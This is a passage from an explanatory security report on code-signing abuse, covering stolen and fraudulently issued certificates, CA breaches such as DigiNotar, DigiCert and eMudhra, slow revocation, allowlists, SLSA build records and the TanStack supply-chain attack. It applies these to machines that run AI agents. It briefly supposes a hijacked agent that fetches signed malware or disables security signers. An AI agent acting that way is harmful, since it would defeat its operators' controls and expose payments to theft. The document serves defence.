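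Criminals have continued to obtain certificates since then. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), a November analysis that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a small security blog, describes malware signed with a three-day certificate from the same Microsoft service. Microsoft has since revoked the certificate, which named an audio-visual company. The analysis does not connect the malware to Fox Tempest.

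Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), published on the same blog later that month, describes malware signed in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. The signature used an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which a CA is supposed to issue only after stricter checks on the applicant. A chiropractor has little reason to sign software, so the most likely explanation is that an impostor applied in the practice's name.

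### Intruders inside a certificate authority

An intruder who controls a CA's systems can bypass the identity check. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates for websites rather than software. Someone used one for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked certificates, but missed the Google one, which came to light in late August after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

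DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had a more limited intrusion in April 2026. The attacker could obtain certificates without issuing any, because DigiCert had already approved them for real customers who had not yet collected them. According to the company's incident report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, an approved order and its initialisation code are together enough to obtain the certificate. Support staff could view a customer's account as the customer would see it, including these codes, so an attacker who took over a support analyst's computer could collect the certificates before the customers did.

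The intrusion began on 2 April, when the attacker posed as a customer and got malware onto support computers. DigiCert found one infected machine the next day but did not find a second until 14 April. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* attributes the delay to missing security software on the second machine. DigiCert first reported that the software was "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", then corrected this to say that nobody had installed it. Bit9 had made the same mistake thirteen years earlier.

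By 17 April, DigiCert had revoked 60 code-signing certificates, 27 of which it linked to the attacker. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. Outsiders had found 11 of the 27 on malware and reported them, and DigiCert's own investigation found the other 16. The malware belonged to the Zhong Stealer family, which researchers have linked to cryptocurrency theft.

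Help Net Security reports that DigiCert called itself "lucky" because a security researcher who had noticed the misuse kept in contact with its support team, which helped the company find the second machine. Without that help, the attacker might have kept collecting certificates for longer than twelve days. A summary by the security training institute SANS quotes DigiCert as saying that the attacker used only a few of the certificates to sign malware.

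DigiCert found no evidence that the attacker had misused other internal systems. Hanspal (2026) says in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a post on DigiCert's blog, that there is no evidence of a broader effect on customers. Antipov (2026) reports in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, an article on a Russian security news site, that the security company Expel attributes the theft to a Chinese group called GoldenEyeDog. Researchers have recorded at least 75 certificates on the group's malware since 2024. At most 27 of these could have come from the April theft, so the group must have obtained at least 48 in some other way.

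DigiCert's identity checks worked in this case. The certificates named real organisations that DigiCert had vetted and that had requested them. The failure occurred during delivery, so a stricter EV check would not have prevented it.

### Weak cryptography

Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, posed as a Microsoft update. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. Attackers could construct two different inputs with the same MD5 digest, so a signature on one was also valid for the other. Flame's makers used this to forge a certificate that led back to Microsoft, without stealing a key or deceiving anyone about their identity. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, consider such attacks largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013.

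A sound algorithm doesn't help if somebody chooses the key badly. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight CA keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company, were easy to guess. Six were for issuing website certificates and two for code-signing certificates. Helme (2026) confirmed the finding for all eight in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. Each private key was a number below 256, when it should have been a random 384-bit number, too large to find by searching. The certificates looked normal, and their public keys passed every structural check.

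Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports that the company blamed a script error and found no evidence of misuse. The certificates dated from April 2025, and Helme points out that anyone who looked at one in the following year and a half could have recovered its key. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because recovering a key this way would have left no break-in or stolen file to investigate.

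Public logs provided a partial check on the six website CAs. Chrome accepts website certificates only if they appear in these logs, and none issued under the six CAs ever did. Code signing has no comparable public record, as Zhao and colleagues note, so nobody can check the other two CAs this way. If someone signed malware under those two and used it against a few targets, it may never be discovered.

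Browser makers blocked the eight eMudhra CAs within days, and the company withdrew from the global website certificate business, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Until then, the damage could have spread far beyond eMudhra's own customers. Endor Labs' *eMudhra CA Compromise* notes that the weak CAs led back to roots trusted by Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Chrome. Sectigo, a much larger CA, had also certified all eight in May 2025, so an organisation that trusted Sectigo's root could have trusted eMudhra's keys without having heard of eMudhra.

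### Counting abused certificates

Individual cases don't show which failures are common. In 2017, Kim and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure this for Windows malware. They started with antivirus reports from millions of computers running Symantec's products. Of about 70 million distinct files in these reports, 1,053,114 carried a digital signature, roughly one in 67.

The researchers removed adware and similar nuisances, along with files for which they lacked full certificate information, leaving 153,853 signed files. They then used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 products flagged it. This left 325 files, few enough to examine by hand, whereas a threshold of five would have left 1,136. Of the 325 files, 189 had a proper signature. The other 136 had signatures that did not match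 the file or that VirusTotal could not read. An attacker can produce such a signature without a stolen key, and any proper check should reject it, but the researchers found 34 antivirus products that it could mislead.

To work out how the attackers had obtained each certificate, the researchers looked for other software signed with it. A certificate found on both malware and harmless programs probably belonged to an honest publisher whose key somebody had stolen or misused. If they found it only on malware, the attacker had more likely obtained it directly from a CA. In those cases, the researchers checked the name and address on the certificate against company directories.

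Researchers identified 72 certificates that were probably compromised and 27 that CAs had issued to impostors. Eight publishers confirmed that they had lost control of a certificate, and five of those had not known until the researchers contacted them. The researchers acknowledge that they could not collect every harmless program, so some certificates they found only on malware may also have been stolen.

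They also found that 88.8% of the malware families each relied on a single certificate, which suggested that most malware authors controlled their own certificates rather than buying signatures from a service. Fox Tempest's business shows how much the market had changed by 2025.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 3,216,113 malicious files collected up to October 2024. They found 43,286 abused certificates, including many attached to signatures that would not verify. Publicly trusted CAs had issued 23,252 of the 43,286, and 11,797 of those were used to sign malware, as opposed to adware and other unwanted programs. The abuse affected 46 CAs.

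The researchers identified the cause of abuse mainly from the reasons that CAs publish when they revoke a certificate, and applied the same labels to other certificates with the same key or owner. Of the 11,797 certificates, they attributed 238 to stolen keys, 184 to stolen identities and 114 to invented identities. They could not determine a cause for the remaining 11,261, or about 95%. In the small labelled group, false identities outnumber stolen keys, the reverse of the 2017 result. That may reflect a real change, since the researchers also saw identity cases increase over time. But the comparison is weak evidence, because so many causes are unknown and the two results used different classification methods.

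They also found that malware signed with a stolen key went undetected on VirusTotal for an average of 66 days, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. In 78% of key thefts, the certificate also kept appearing on new harmless software. An owner who doesn't know about a theft goes on signing as usual, which hides the thief's files among the genuine ones.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each CA's share of abused certificates with its share of legitimate signing. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign did badly. Microsoft did so well that they suggested it might be highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data ended about seven months before Fox Tempest began operating with Microsoft's certificates. A good record is evidence of how well a CA's checks worked in the past, but criminals can switch to that CA once they find a way around them.

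### The arithmetic of trusting many signers

A trusted signer is any party whose signature a system accepts. Suppose that each signer has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, and that the failures are independent. One signer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so all n signers do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

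1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an illustrative p of 0.5%, the chance is about 2.5% for 5 signers and 63% for 200. The six publishers on the agent machine with 40 programs would give about 3%. Nobody knows the true value of p, because there is no complete list of code-signing certificates against which to count the abused ones. But the length of the list matters for any plausible value:

| Chance that one signer is compromised in a year | 5 signers | 50 signers | 200 signers |
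|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 98% |

When signers share a CA or a signing service, their failures tend to happen together, so it is wrong to assume they are independent. One script error exposed eight eMudhra keys, and one intrusion at DigiCert gave the attacker certificates belonging to many customers.

This makes the formula overestimate how often something goes wrong. If all the signers fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one failure is just p, however long the list is. Whatever the dependence between signers, the true figure is between p and n × p. That range is 0.5% to 2.5% for 5 signers, but 0.5% to 100% for 200, which is too wide to be much use. Shared failures are rarer than the formula implies, but one may force an organisation to stop trusting a large part of its list on the same day.

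Signers also differ in how well they protect their keys. If four signers each have a 0.1% chance of being compromised and a fifth has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5.4%, nearly all of it due to the fifth. Removing the fifth signer therefore reduces the risk more than removing the other four. An attacker who compromises a signer still has to get the signed file onto the machine and run it to do harm there.

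Some policies accept any publicly trusted certificate, so they trust far more than 200 signers. Kim and colleagues found that Windows 10 came with 28 code-signing roots belonging to 14 CAs, and that any CA can issue a certificate to any publisher. Such a policy therefore trusts every customer of these CAs, including the impostors. The formula adds little here, because the record already shows that some of these signers are malicious at any given time. The policy still stops unsigned malware and makes the attacker find or buy a signature, but Fox Tempest's customers paid only thousands of dollars for one, which may be a small expense for a ransomware group.

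A short private list of approved publishers would have blocked most of the malware in this section. The accounts agent's machine, with its six approved publishers, would reject a file signed in the name of a chiropractor or an audio-visual company, even though the signature is valid. It would also reject Fox Tempest's files unless the group had impersonated one of the six, and files signed with the certificates taken from DigiCert unless one of the customers was on the list.

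The list is weaker against an attacker who chooses a target. Stuxnet's makers needed drivers that Windows would accept, and a machine with hardware from either Taiwanese company could easily have had that company on its allowlist. An attacker who wants to reach a particular organisation's agents can find out which suppliers the organisation trusts and attack the weakest, so p for that supplier can no longer be treated as a background rate.

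Hash rules block newly signed malware between updates because its digest hasn't been approved. The risk returns at each update, when the administrator relies on the supplier's signature.

This mainly concerns malicious tools, because their code has to get past the allowlist. But a hijacked agent that can download and start programs may fetch the attacker's signed file itself, so the attacker doesn't need an advertisement or a fake website to persuade a person to download it. If the machine accepts any publicly trusted certificate, the allowlist won't stop the file from running.

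### Hardware-held keys and stricter identity checks

The usual defence against key theft is to keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files internally and does not release the key. An intruder who takes over the connected computer still cannot copy the key. *Updates & Announcements*, from the CA SSL.com, says the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's standards body, now requires publishers to store code-signing keys on such devices, on other encrypted hardware or in an equivalent cloud service. SSL.com's last certificates with keys stored in ordinary files were due to expire before June 2026.

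Stricter identity checks work at the other end, before the CA issues a certificate. The CA can ask for more documents, contact the organisation through independently obtained details, or look for several applications from the same person. Neither defence covers all five failures:

| Failure | Hardware-held keys | Stricter identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Prevent an intruder from copying the key | No effect |
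| Signing system used without taking the key | Little effect while the intruder has access | No effect |
| CA deceived about identity | No effect, since the impostor can use approved hardware too | The main defence |
| CA compromised | Protect the CA's key from copying, but not from use | No effect if the intruder bypasses the checks |
| Weak cryptography | Can generate strong keys, but cannot repair a broken hash function | No effect |

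Keeping a signing key in a hardware device can limit an attacker to temporary misuse instead of permanent theft. If OpenAI's signing job had used a key that never left such a device, the malicious package could not have copied it. The package might still have made the device sign a file while the job was running. That would be a smaller loss, since the attacker's access would end with the job, but one signature on the right file can be all an attacker needs. DigiNotar kept its CA keys in hardware modules, and the intruder used them without removing them from the modules.

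Preventing this misuse requires controlling who can request a signature or collect a certificate. SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert now requires multi-factor authentication for administrative work and no longer shows initialisation codes to support staff viewing a customer's account. It also restricts the types of file customers can send to its support team and has improved its logs. A publisher could require a second person to approve each release before the hardware signs it.

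A machine that accepts every public CA is only as well protected against impostors as the least careful CA allows. When Microsoft tightened its identity checks, Fox Tempest looked for another provider. Zhao and colleagues found that abusers deliberately apply to CAs in countries where checks are lax, and that they obtain several certificates under the same or slightly altered names so that the others still work when a CA revokes one. Among the ten largest CAs, the researchers found no significant relationship between the price of a certificate and how often criminals abuse that CA's certificates, so price doesn't help in choosing which CAs to accept.

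An organisation can choose which of these CAs its agents' machines accept, even though it can't raise the standards of them all. A publisher rule in App Control names both a CA and a company, so if a developer uses DigiCert, the rule for that developer will reject a certificate issued in its name by any other CA. An impostor would then have to deceive DigiCert, but the rule would still accept a certificate stolen from DigiCert's own support desk.

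## How a bad signature is noticed and withdrawn

Suppose a thief copies the signing key of the company that supplies the accounts agent's payment program and uses it to sign a malicious version. The signature will verify until the CA revokes the supplier's certificate and the agent's machine receives notice of the revocation. First, someone has to notice the malicious file and report it, and the CA has to investigate, revoke the certificate and publish the revocation. Meanwhile, any machine that trusts the supplier will accept the file.

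### Discovery and the CA's decision

Zhao and colleagues found that malicious files were first detected on VirusTotal an average of 51 days after they were signed. The true average is probably longer, because their data can't include malware that no antivirus product ever detected.

The CA then usually has to hear about the file from someone else, such as an antivirus company or the certificate's owner. Zhao and colleagues describe CAs as passive, rarely monitoring what their customers sign. The industry's current rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), require a CA to accept reports around the clock and start investigating within 24 hours, but set no deadline for finishing. Once the CA has evidence of a compromised key, or reasonable assurance that the certificate signed malware, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. It may wait longer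 if a platform supplier such as Microsoft requests a delay because immediate revocation could do widespread damage.

These stricter deadlines date from April 2024. Revocation was much slower before then, as *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) showed in the first end-to-end measurement of revocation for Windows code signing. The researchers collected 145,582 certificates and found the addresses of 215 revocation lists in them. Because a list does not record when the CA added each entry, they downloaded the lists every day from April to September 2017. CAs added 2,617 certificates to the lists during this period. The researchers identified 254 that had signed known malware, and compared the day antivirus products first detected the malware with the day the certificate appeared on a list.

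The average delay was 171.4 days and the longest was 1,553 days, or more than four years. The median was only 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases accounts for much of the average. At the time, CAs had seven days to act after an alert. The researchers could not see when anyone had alerted the CAs, so the figures don't show how much of the delay was the CAs' fault.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had found, using a method that ecologists use to count wildlife. If one survey finds n₁ certificates, a second finds n₂, and p of them are in both, the estimated total is:

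N = n₁ × n₂ / p

If two surveys found 100 and 80 certificates, with 20 in common, the estimated total would be 400, although the surveys found only 160 between them. The actual surveys were Symantec's records and VirusTotal. On average, the estimated total was 2.74 times the number of certificates observed, so about 36.5% of the total had been observed. The true share is probably lower, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

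Newer data are also discouraging. Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 certificates from public CAs on malware, and CAs had revoked 2,072 of them (17.56%). About 40% of the malware files signed with the 11,797 certificates still passed Microsoft's signature check, including its check for revocation. The researchers collected files up to October 2024, only six months after the 24-hour rule took effect, so their results provide little evidence about whether the rule works.

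### Revocation lists and online status checks

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a file signed by the CA that lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked and the date from which each revocation applies. The certificate includes the list's address. A machine downloads the list, verifies the CA's signature and looks for the serial number. The machine can instead use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which it queries the CA's server about a single certificate and gets a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

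Neither method is immediate. The CA/Browser Forum requires a new list at least every seven days and lets each list remain valid for up to ten. If a CA revokes a certificate just after issuing a list, a machine that stored that list may rely on it for the full ten days. In 2017, though, about 90% of the working lists that changed at all were renewed daily. CAs don't have to offer OCSP for code signing, and those that do may give answers valid for up to ten days.

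Publication can also fail. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates with no address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server, and 13 lists they could never reach. CAs had added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them. One CA explained that its system had been deleting entries once the certificates expired. For 19 certificates, the CA's list showed "revoked" while its OCSP server returned "good". Windows checked the server first and did not then check the list, so it accepted malware signed with these certificates.

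Makers of browsers and operating systems can bypass the CA's lists by sending their own updates, as they did in October 2026 for the eight weak eMudhra CA keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), a researcher reported the keys on 17 October. Firefox and Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th, and Microsoft on the 20th.

Other software took longer because it ignores revocation information or keeps its own list of trusted roots. hoakley (2026), in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*, reports that some command-line tools on Macs still used an uncorrected list after Apple blocked the keys elsewhere in the system. Apple corrected the list on 9 November for the three newest versions of macOS and on 20 November for versions back to 2019. Owners of older Macs had to edit the list by hand.

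This matters for agents because their tools are often Python or JavaScript programs. A widely used Python package of root certificates received a fix on 19 October, but the fix for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, was still pending when Jackson published the next day. So one tool on an agent's machine could have trusted a remote server that another tool on the same machine rejected.

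### When the machine cannot reach the CA

When a machine can't find out whether a program's certificate has been revoked, it can either run the program anyway (soft-fail) or refuse to run it (hard-fail). Industry rules in 2018 called for treating such a program as unsigned. But Kim and colleagues, who recommended hard-fail, found that Windows 7 and Windows 10 generally used soft-fail, running the program with no extra warning unless they found an explicit revocation.

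Soft-fail is convenient because servers go down and laptops go offline. But it makes revocation least dependable when an attacker controls the network and can block the check. It also hides permanent failures, since the machine cannot distinguish a list that has disappeared for good from one that is unreachable during a brief loss of connection.

Under hard-fail, the accounts agent's machine may be so well isolated that it has no route to the CA's server, and it would then refuse every signed program it had to check. The organisation could download the lists on another machine and distribute copies internally. The copies are as trustworthy as the originals because the CA has signed them. But if somebody forgets to renew the copies and they expire, the agent stops working. For a machine that sends payments, that is probably better than running a program whose signature may have been withdrawn.

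### Timestamps and the date of a revocation

A trusted timestamp keeps a file's signature valid after the publisher's certificate expires, provided the publisher signed the file while the certificate was valid. When the publisher signs the file, an independent timestamp authority adds its own signed statement of the time. Without the timestamp, the signature would expire with the certificate, and publishers would have to keep re-signing old software.

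Malware benefits in the same way. If the thief signs and timestamps the fake payment program on 10 May and the certificate expires in July, the program will still verify for years afterwards. A CA therefore has to be able to revoke expired certificates.

The CA also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Files with a timestamp before that date remain valid. Suppose the supplier's certificate dates from 1 April, the supplier released a genuine update on 1 June, and someone discovered the theft on 20 June:

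| Date of revocation | Thief's file of 10 May | Genuine update of 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June (discovery) | Still valid | Still valid |
| 10 May or shortly before | Invalid | Invalid, so the supplier must re-sign it |
| 1 April (date of issue) | Invalid | Invalid, along with everything else signed with the certificate |

Revoking a certificate from the date of discovery leaves the malware's signature valid. The CA/Browser Forum recommends using the earliest date of suspected compromise instead. If an impostor obtained the certificate, the CA can safely revoke it from the date of issue, because there are no legitimate signatures to preserve. Sectigo did this for a certificate used to sign a fake PDF viewer, according to Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026).

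CAs have often set the revocation date too late. Kim and colleagues found that 132 of 5,410 revocations were dated after the certificate had expired, so they had no effect on any properly timestamped file. In a smaller sample where they could compare dates, 45 of 891 certificates had signed malware before the revocation date, by up to 1,019 days. (The study's summary gives 62 certificates.) Zhao and colleagues found the wrong date on 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, or 23.78%. The higher rate doesn't prove that CAs got worse, because this later sample consisted only of certificates known to have signed malicious software.

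Some certificates can't be revoked. Windows requires a CA to sign its revocation list with the key of the intermediate CA that issued the certificate. When that intermediate CA's own certificate expires, the CA may have to destroy the key, and then it can't sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call the affected certificates "ghost certificates". They found 3,789 that met the conditions, 39% of the abused certificates that CAs had not revoked. A major CA confirmed that it could not revoke one they had reported. Timestamped malware signed with a ghost certificate can remain valid indefinitely. The researchers suggest that Windows should accept revocation information signed with a separate key.

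### Shorter certificate lifetimes

One remedy for slow revocation is to let certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate fell from 39 months to 460 days on 1 March 2026 (Coclin, 2025, *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change*). A thief who steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life can sign with it for, on average, half of that life. For certificates with the maximum lifetime, the change therefore cuts the average from about 19 months to under 8. For Microsoft's 72-hour certificates, the average is 36 hours.

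A short certificate lifetime limits when a thief can sign files, but files timestamped during that period remain valid after the certificate expires. A file that the thief signs and timestamps on the first day of a three-day certificate still verifies on the fourth day, so the CA has to revoke the certificate as it would a longer-lived one.

The new 460-day limit also does little to stop impostors, who tend to use a certificate as soon as they get it. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the certificates issued to stolen or invented identities were valid for about one year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. The limit would therefore not have affected most of these impostors.

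An impostor can also apply again, as Fox Tempest did on a large scale. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes malware signed in the name of "Myiesha Parish". After that certificate was revoked, the same build appeared with a new signature, dated 4 December, in the name of "Carman Tew". SSL.com had issued both certificates. Zhao and colleagues traced a case in which Sectigo revoked an abuser's first two certificates, then issued 16 more to the same abuser under fake identities and eventually revoked only seven of them. The rules forbid a CA to issue certificates to anyone it has found deliberately signing malware, but the CA can refuse such applicants only if it recognises them.

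### Public logs

A CA can't revoke a certificate that nobody knows is fraudulent. For websites, Certificate Transparency addresses this with the public logs that Chrome requires. The CA submits each new certificate to several logs, whose operators return signed promises to publish it. Each log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash, so auditors can detect whether its operator has altered or deleted an entry. Domain owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

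Such a search could have revealed DigiNotar's fraudulent Google certificate without waiting for an Iranian user to report a warning. But logging does not prevent certificates from being misissued. Logs accept fraudulent certificates as well as legitimate ones, and a fraudulent certificate works until someone notices the entry and browsers stop accepting it. That may never happen if the domain's owner does not check the log.

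Code signing has only partial substitutes for a public log. Rogue Authority mentions CertGraveyard, a public database that lists certificates used to sign malware, but only after someone has found the malware. Sigstore, a signing service used mainly for open-source software, keeps a public log, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that CAs keep a similar one.

A log of certificates alone would help to expose impostors but not stolen keys, because a thief uses the owner's genuine certificate. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed that publishers also log the hash of every file they sign for public release. The payment program's supplier could compare the log with its own releases and find the thief's file, and the CA would then know what date to set for the revocation. Machines would have to refuse files that are not in the log, because otherwise the thief could avoid detection by not logging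 the file.

Impostors would still be harder to find than on the web, because a company name can be spelled in many ways while a domain name is exact. Zhao and colleagues found applicants who replaced a letter in a company's name with one that looks the same, so a search for the correct name would miss the certificate.

### Tool calls in 72 hours

These delays were tolerable when a person had to open each malicious file. An agent works faster. Suppose the accounts agent calls its tools 12 times a minute, day and night, and the payment program is the thief's version. If someone discovers the theft on a Friday evening and the machine refuses the program on Monday evening, the number of calls in between is:

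12 × 60 × 72 = 51,840

The same calculation for the other delays gives:

| Delay | Length | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator disables the signer an hour after an alarm | 1 hour | 720 |
| CA revokes at its deadline, once it has evidence | 24 hours | 17,280 |
| Weekend example, or the life of a three-day certificate | 72 hours | 51,840 |
| Machine relies on a stored revocation list | Up to 10 days | 172,800 |
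| Median time from detection to revocation in 2017 | 38 days | 656,640 |
| Average time from signing to first detection | 51 days | About 880,000 |

Because these delays add up, the machine may accept the program for 11 days after the CA has its evidence, even if the CA meets its deadline and publishes its lists on time. Those 11 days amount to 190,080 calls.

The calculation counts opportunities for harm. Not every call does harm, since some go to other tools and the thief may want only one large payment. But the calculation shows that a process that takes days gives little protection against an agent that acts every five seconds. A daily payment limit helps more. If a gateway outside the payment program enforces the £5,000 daily limit, the thief can take at most £20,000 in 72 hours, since that period can include parts of four calendar days.

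### Disabling a signer locally

Without waiting for the CA, an administrator at the organisation can add a deny rule to App Control that blocks everything signed with the supplier's certificate. The block takes effect as soon as the new policy reaches the machine. It doesn't need a connection to the CA, and it also works on ghost certificates.

The block also stops the supplier's genuine programs, so the accounts agent can't pay anyone until there is a replacement. A more precise method is to replace the rule that trusts the publisher with hash rules for the versions installed before the theft. The administrator can prepare these hashes in advance. Otherwise, somebody has to work out during the emergency which versions are safe.

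Some signers, such as Microsoft on a Windows machine, are too important to disable. During the eMudhra incident, Jackson published instructions for distrusting the affected roots on Linux, but advised ordinary users against following them. One of the two roots belonged to Sectigo, so removing it would also have affected certificates unrelated to eMudhra.

The allowlist checks a program only when it starts, so the administrator also has to shut down the payment program if it is already running. The agent must not be able to reverse the change. It shouldn't be able to disable signers freely either, because a hijacked agent could disable the signer of the machine's security software.

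A local switch removes the wait for the CA and its lists, but not the time before anyone notices the theft. An organisation could connect the switch to an automatic alarm, such as one triggered by a payment to an unknown account, and cut the delay after the alarm to a minute, or 12 calls. The program's behaviour has to trigger the alarm, because its signature looks normal until it is revoked.

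## Signed records of how software was built

A publisher's signature does not show whether malicious code was added during the build, so the user's system can also check a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of how the program was built. The build service, which turns source code into a finished program, records its own identity, the source code it used and the settings it received, then signs the record. The user's system compares this record with a policy before accepting the program.

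The main specification for such records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It contrasts them with ordinary code signatures, whose meaning the signer and the verifier must agree on beforehand. A supplier's signature could mean that the supplier wrote the program, tested it or merely passed it on. A build record is an attestation, so it includes the facts explicitly, and the signature only shows who vouches for them.

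### One build record and the policy that checks it

Suppose the supplier of the accounts agent's payment program builds version 4.2 on a hosted build service, meaning one that runs on the provider's machines. The steps of the build are in a file called a workflow, which the supplier keeps with its source code. In SLSA's format, the record and the company's policy might look like this:

| Field | Content of the record | What the policy requires |
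|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished program | Same hash as the file received |
| Builder | Identity of the build service | The service that the supplier normally uses |
| Build type | "Run a workflow from a source repository" | The same type |
| External parameters | The supplier's repository, release 4.2, the release workflow | The official repository, a release version, the release workflow and nothing unexpected |
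| Dependencies | Exact source revision and the libraries fetched, where known | Optional check |
| Run details | Run number, start and finish times | No check |
| Signature | Made with the build service's key | A key that the company trusts for this builder |

The policy rejects the program if anyone changed it after the build, because the hash no longer matches. It rejects a program built from somebody else's copy of the repository, even if the right service built it. It also rejects a program built from the right repository with a debugging workflow. It must reject a program that has no record too, since otherwise an attacker could leave the record out.

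App Control's rules don't cover build records, so the company would check the record when an update arrives and then add the file's hash to the allowlist. The administrator of the agent machine with 40 programs already has to confirm that each update is genuine, and the build record is better evidence of that than the publisher's signature alone.

SLSA describes three ways to decide what values the policy should expect: accept the first version and raise an alert if a later record differs, get the values from the supplier, or derive them from the package's name. Go uses the last method, because a Go package's name is the address of its source repository. Anyone who can edit the expected values can make the policy accept a malicious program. SLSA suggests that two people should approve such edits. An agent that installs its own tools should not be able to make them at all.

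Different services also need a common format for their records. The in-toto framework, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, provides one. An in-toto attestation has an envelope with the signature, a statement that identifies the file by its hash, and a "predicate" with facts about the file, such as details of a build, a code review or a scan for known vulnerabilities. SLSA specifies what the predicate must contain when it describes a build.

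### The SLSA build levels

A build record is only as reliable as the service that writes it. SLSA therefore grades builds:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A build record exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
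| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from its signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

At Level 2, the build service writes most of the record and must have some barrier to stop the developer's build steps from changing it, though SLSA sets no minimum strength for that barrier. At Level 3, no build may access the secrets used to sign records, or influence another build that runs at the same time or later. A build also may not put false entries in a cache (a store of files that later builds reuse to save time) that another build uses. SLSA considers Level 3 suitable for most software releases, but says it usually requires significant changes to existing build services.

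The user's system keeps its own list of trusted build services and the highest level it accepts from each, because a valid signature does not show the level. To fill in that list, someone has to assess how well each service isolates its builds. A service's provider can publish its own assessment or hire an auditor.

A level also applies to a single build and not to the libraries that went into it, so a Level 3 program can contain a Level 0 library. SLSA levels work this way because a stricter rule would have forced everyone to wait for the suppliers at the start of the chain, including those who built the earlier compilers used to build today's. Few organisations can check the records for every library themselves. They can instead add a verifier to the signers they trust and rely on its verification summary attestation, a single signed result that covers many records.

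Level 0 is for development and test software built and run on the same machine. That describes most scripts a coding agent writes, so build records do little to control scripts that aren't on the allowlist but run through an allowed interpreter.

### Sigstore and trusted publishing

A publisher that signs every build needs a signing key within reach of its build system, where an intruder may find it. Sigstore avoids storing a key by issuing a new certificate for each signing job:

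1. The build service gives the job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow is running. The token uses a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
2. The job generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity and expires after about ten minutes.
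4. The job signs the build record, Sigstore enters the signature in its public log, and the job discards the private key.

The log entry serves as a timestamp, so the record can still be verified after the certificate expires. An intruder has no long-lived key to copy, but anyone who obtains the identity token while it is valid can get a certificate in the workflow's name. The token therefore needs the same protection as a long-lived signing key.

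Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token to control uploads to a package registry, from which developers download libraries. Maintainers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, used to keep long-lived upload tokens, and anyone who stole one could publish in the maintainer's name. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which workflow may release a package, and the registry checks that workflow's identity token at each release. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains that GitHub, which owns npm, put trusted publishing first in its advice to maintainers after an earlier attack by the Shai-Hulud worm.

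Nine days before the TanStack attack, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) warned against relying too much on trusted publishing, which verifies who published a package but not whether that person meant to. Its author, who maintains Node.js software, had been a target of the campaign that compromised Axios. In the Axios attack, the attacker took over a maintainer's logged-in browser session, so the registry could not distinguish the attacker from the maintainer.

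### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* says the project "did everything right on paper". Its maintainers used two-factor authentication and trusted publishing, and every release had a signed build record. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, all through the project's own release process.

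The SLSA project's account of the attack identifies three guarantees that failed in sequence. First, unapproved code from an outsider's proposed change ran with the project's own privileges. Second, this code altered a cache shared with the release workflow, so a later release job loaded malicious files. Third, those files gave the attackers access to the job's identity token.

With the token, the attackers could upload packages and obtain Sigstore certificates for the build records. They didn't need to steal an npm password or upload token, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises TanStack's review. InfoQ also reports that developers worry that one compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository.

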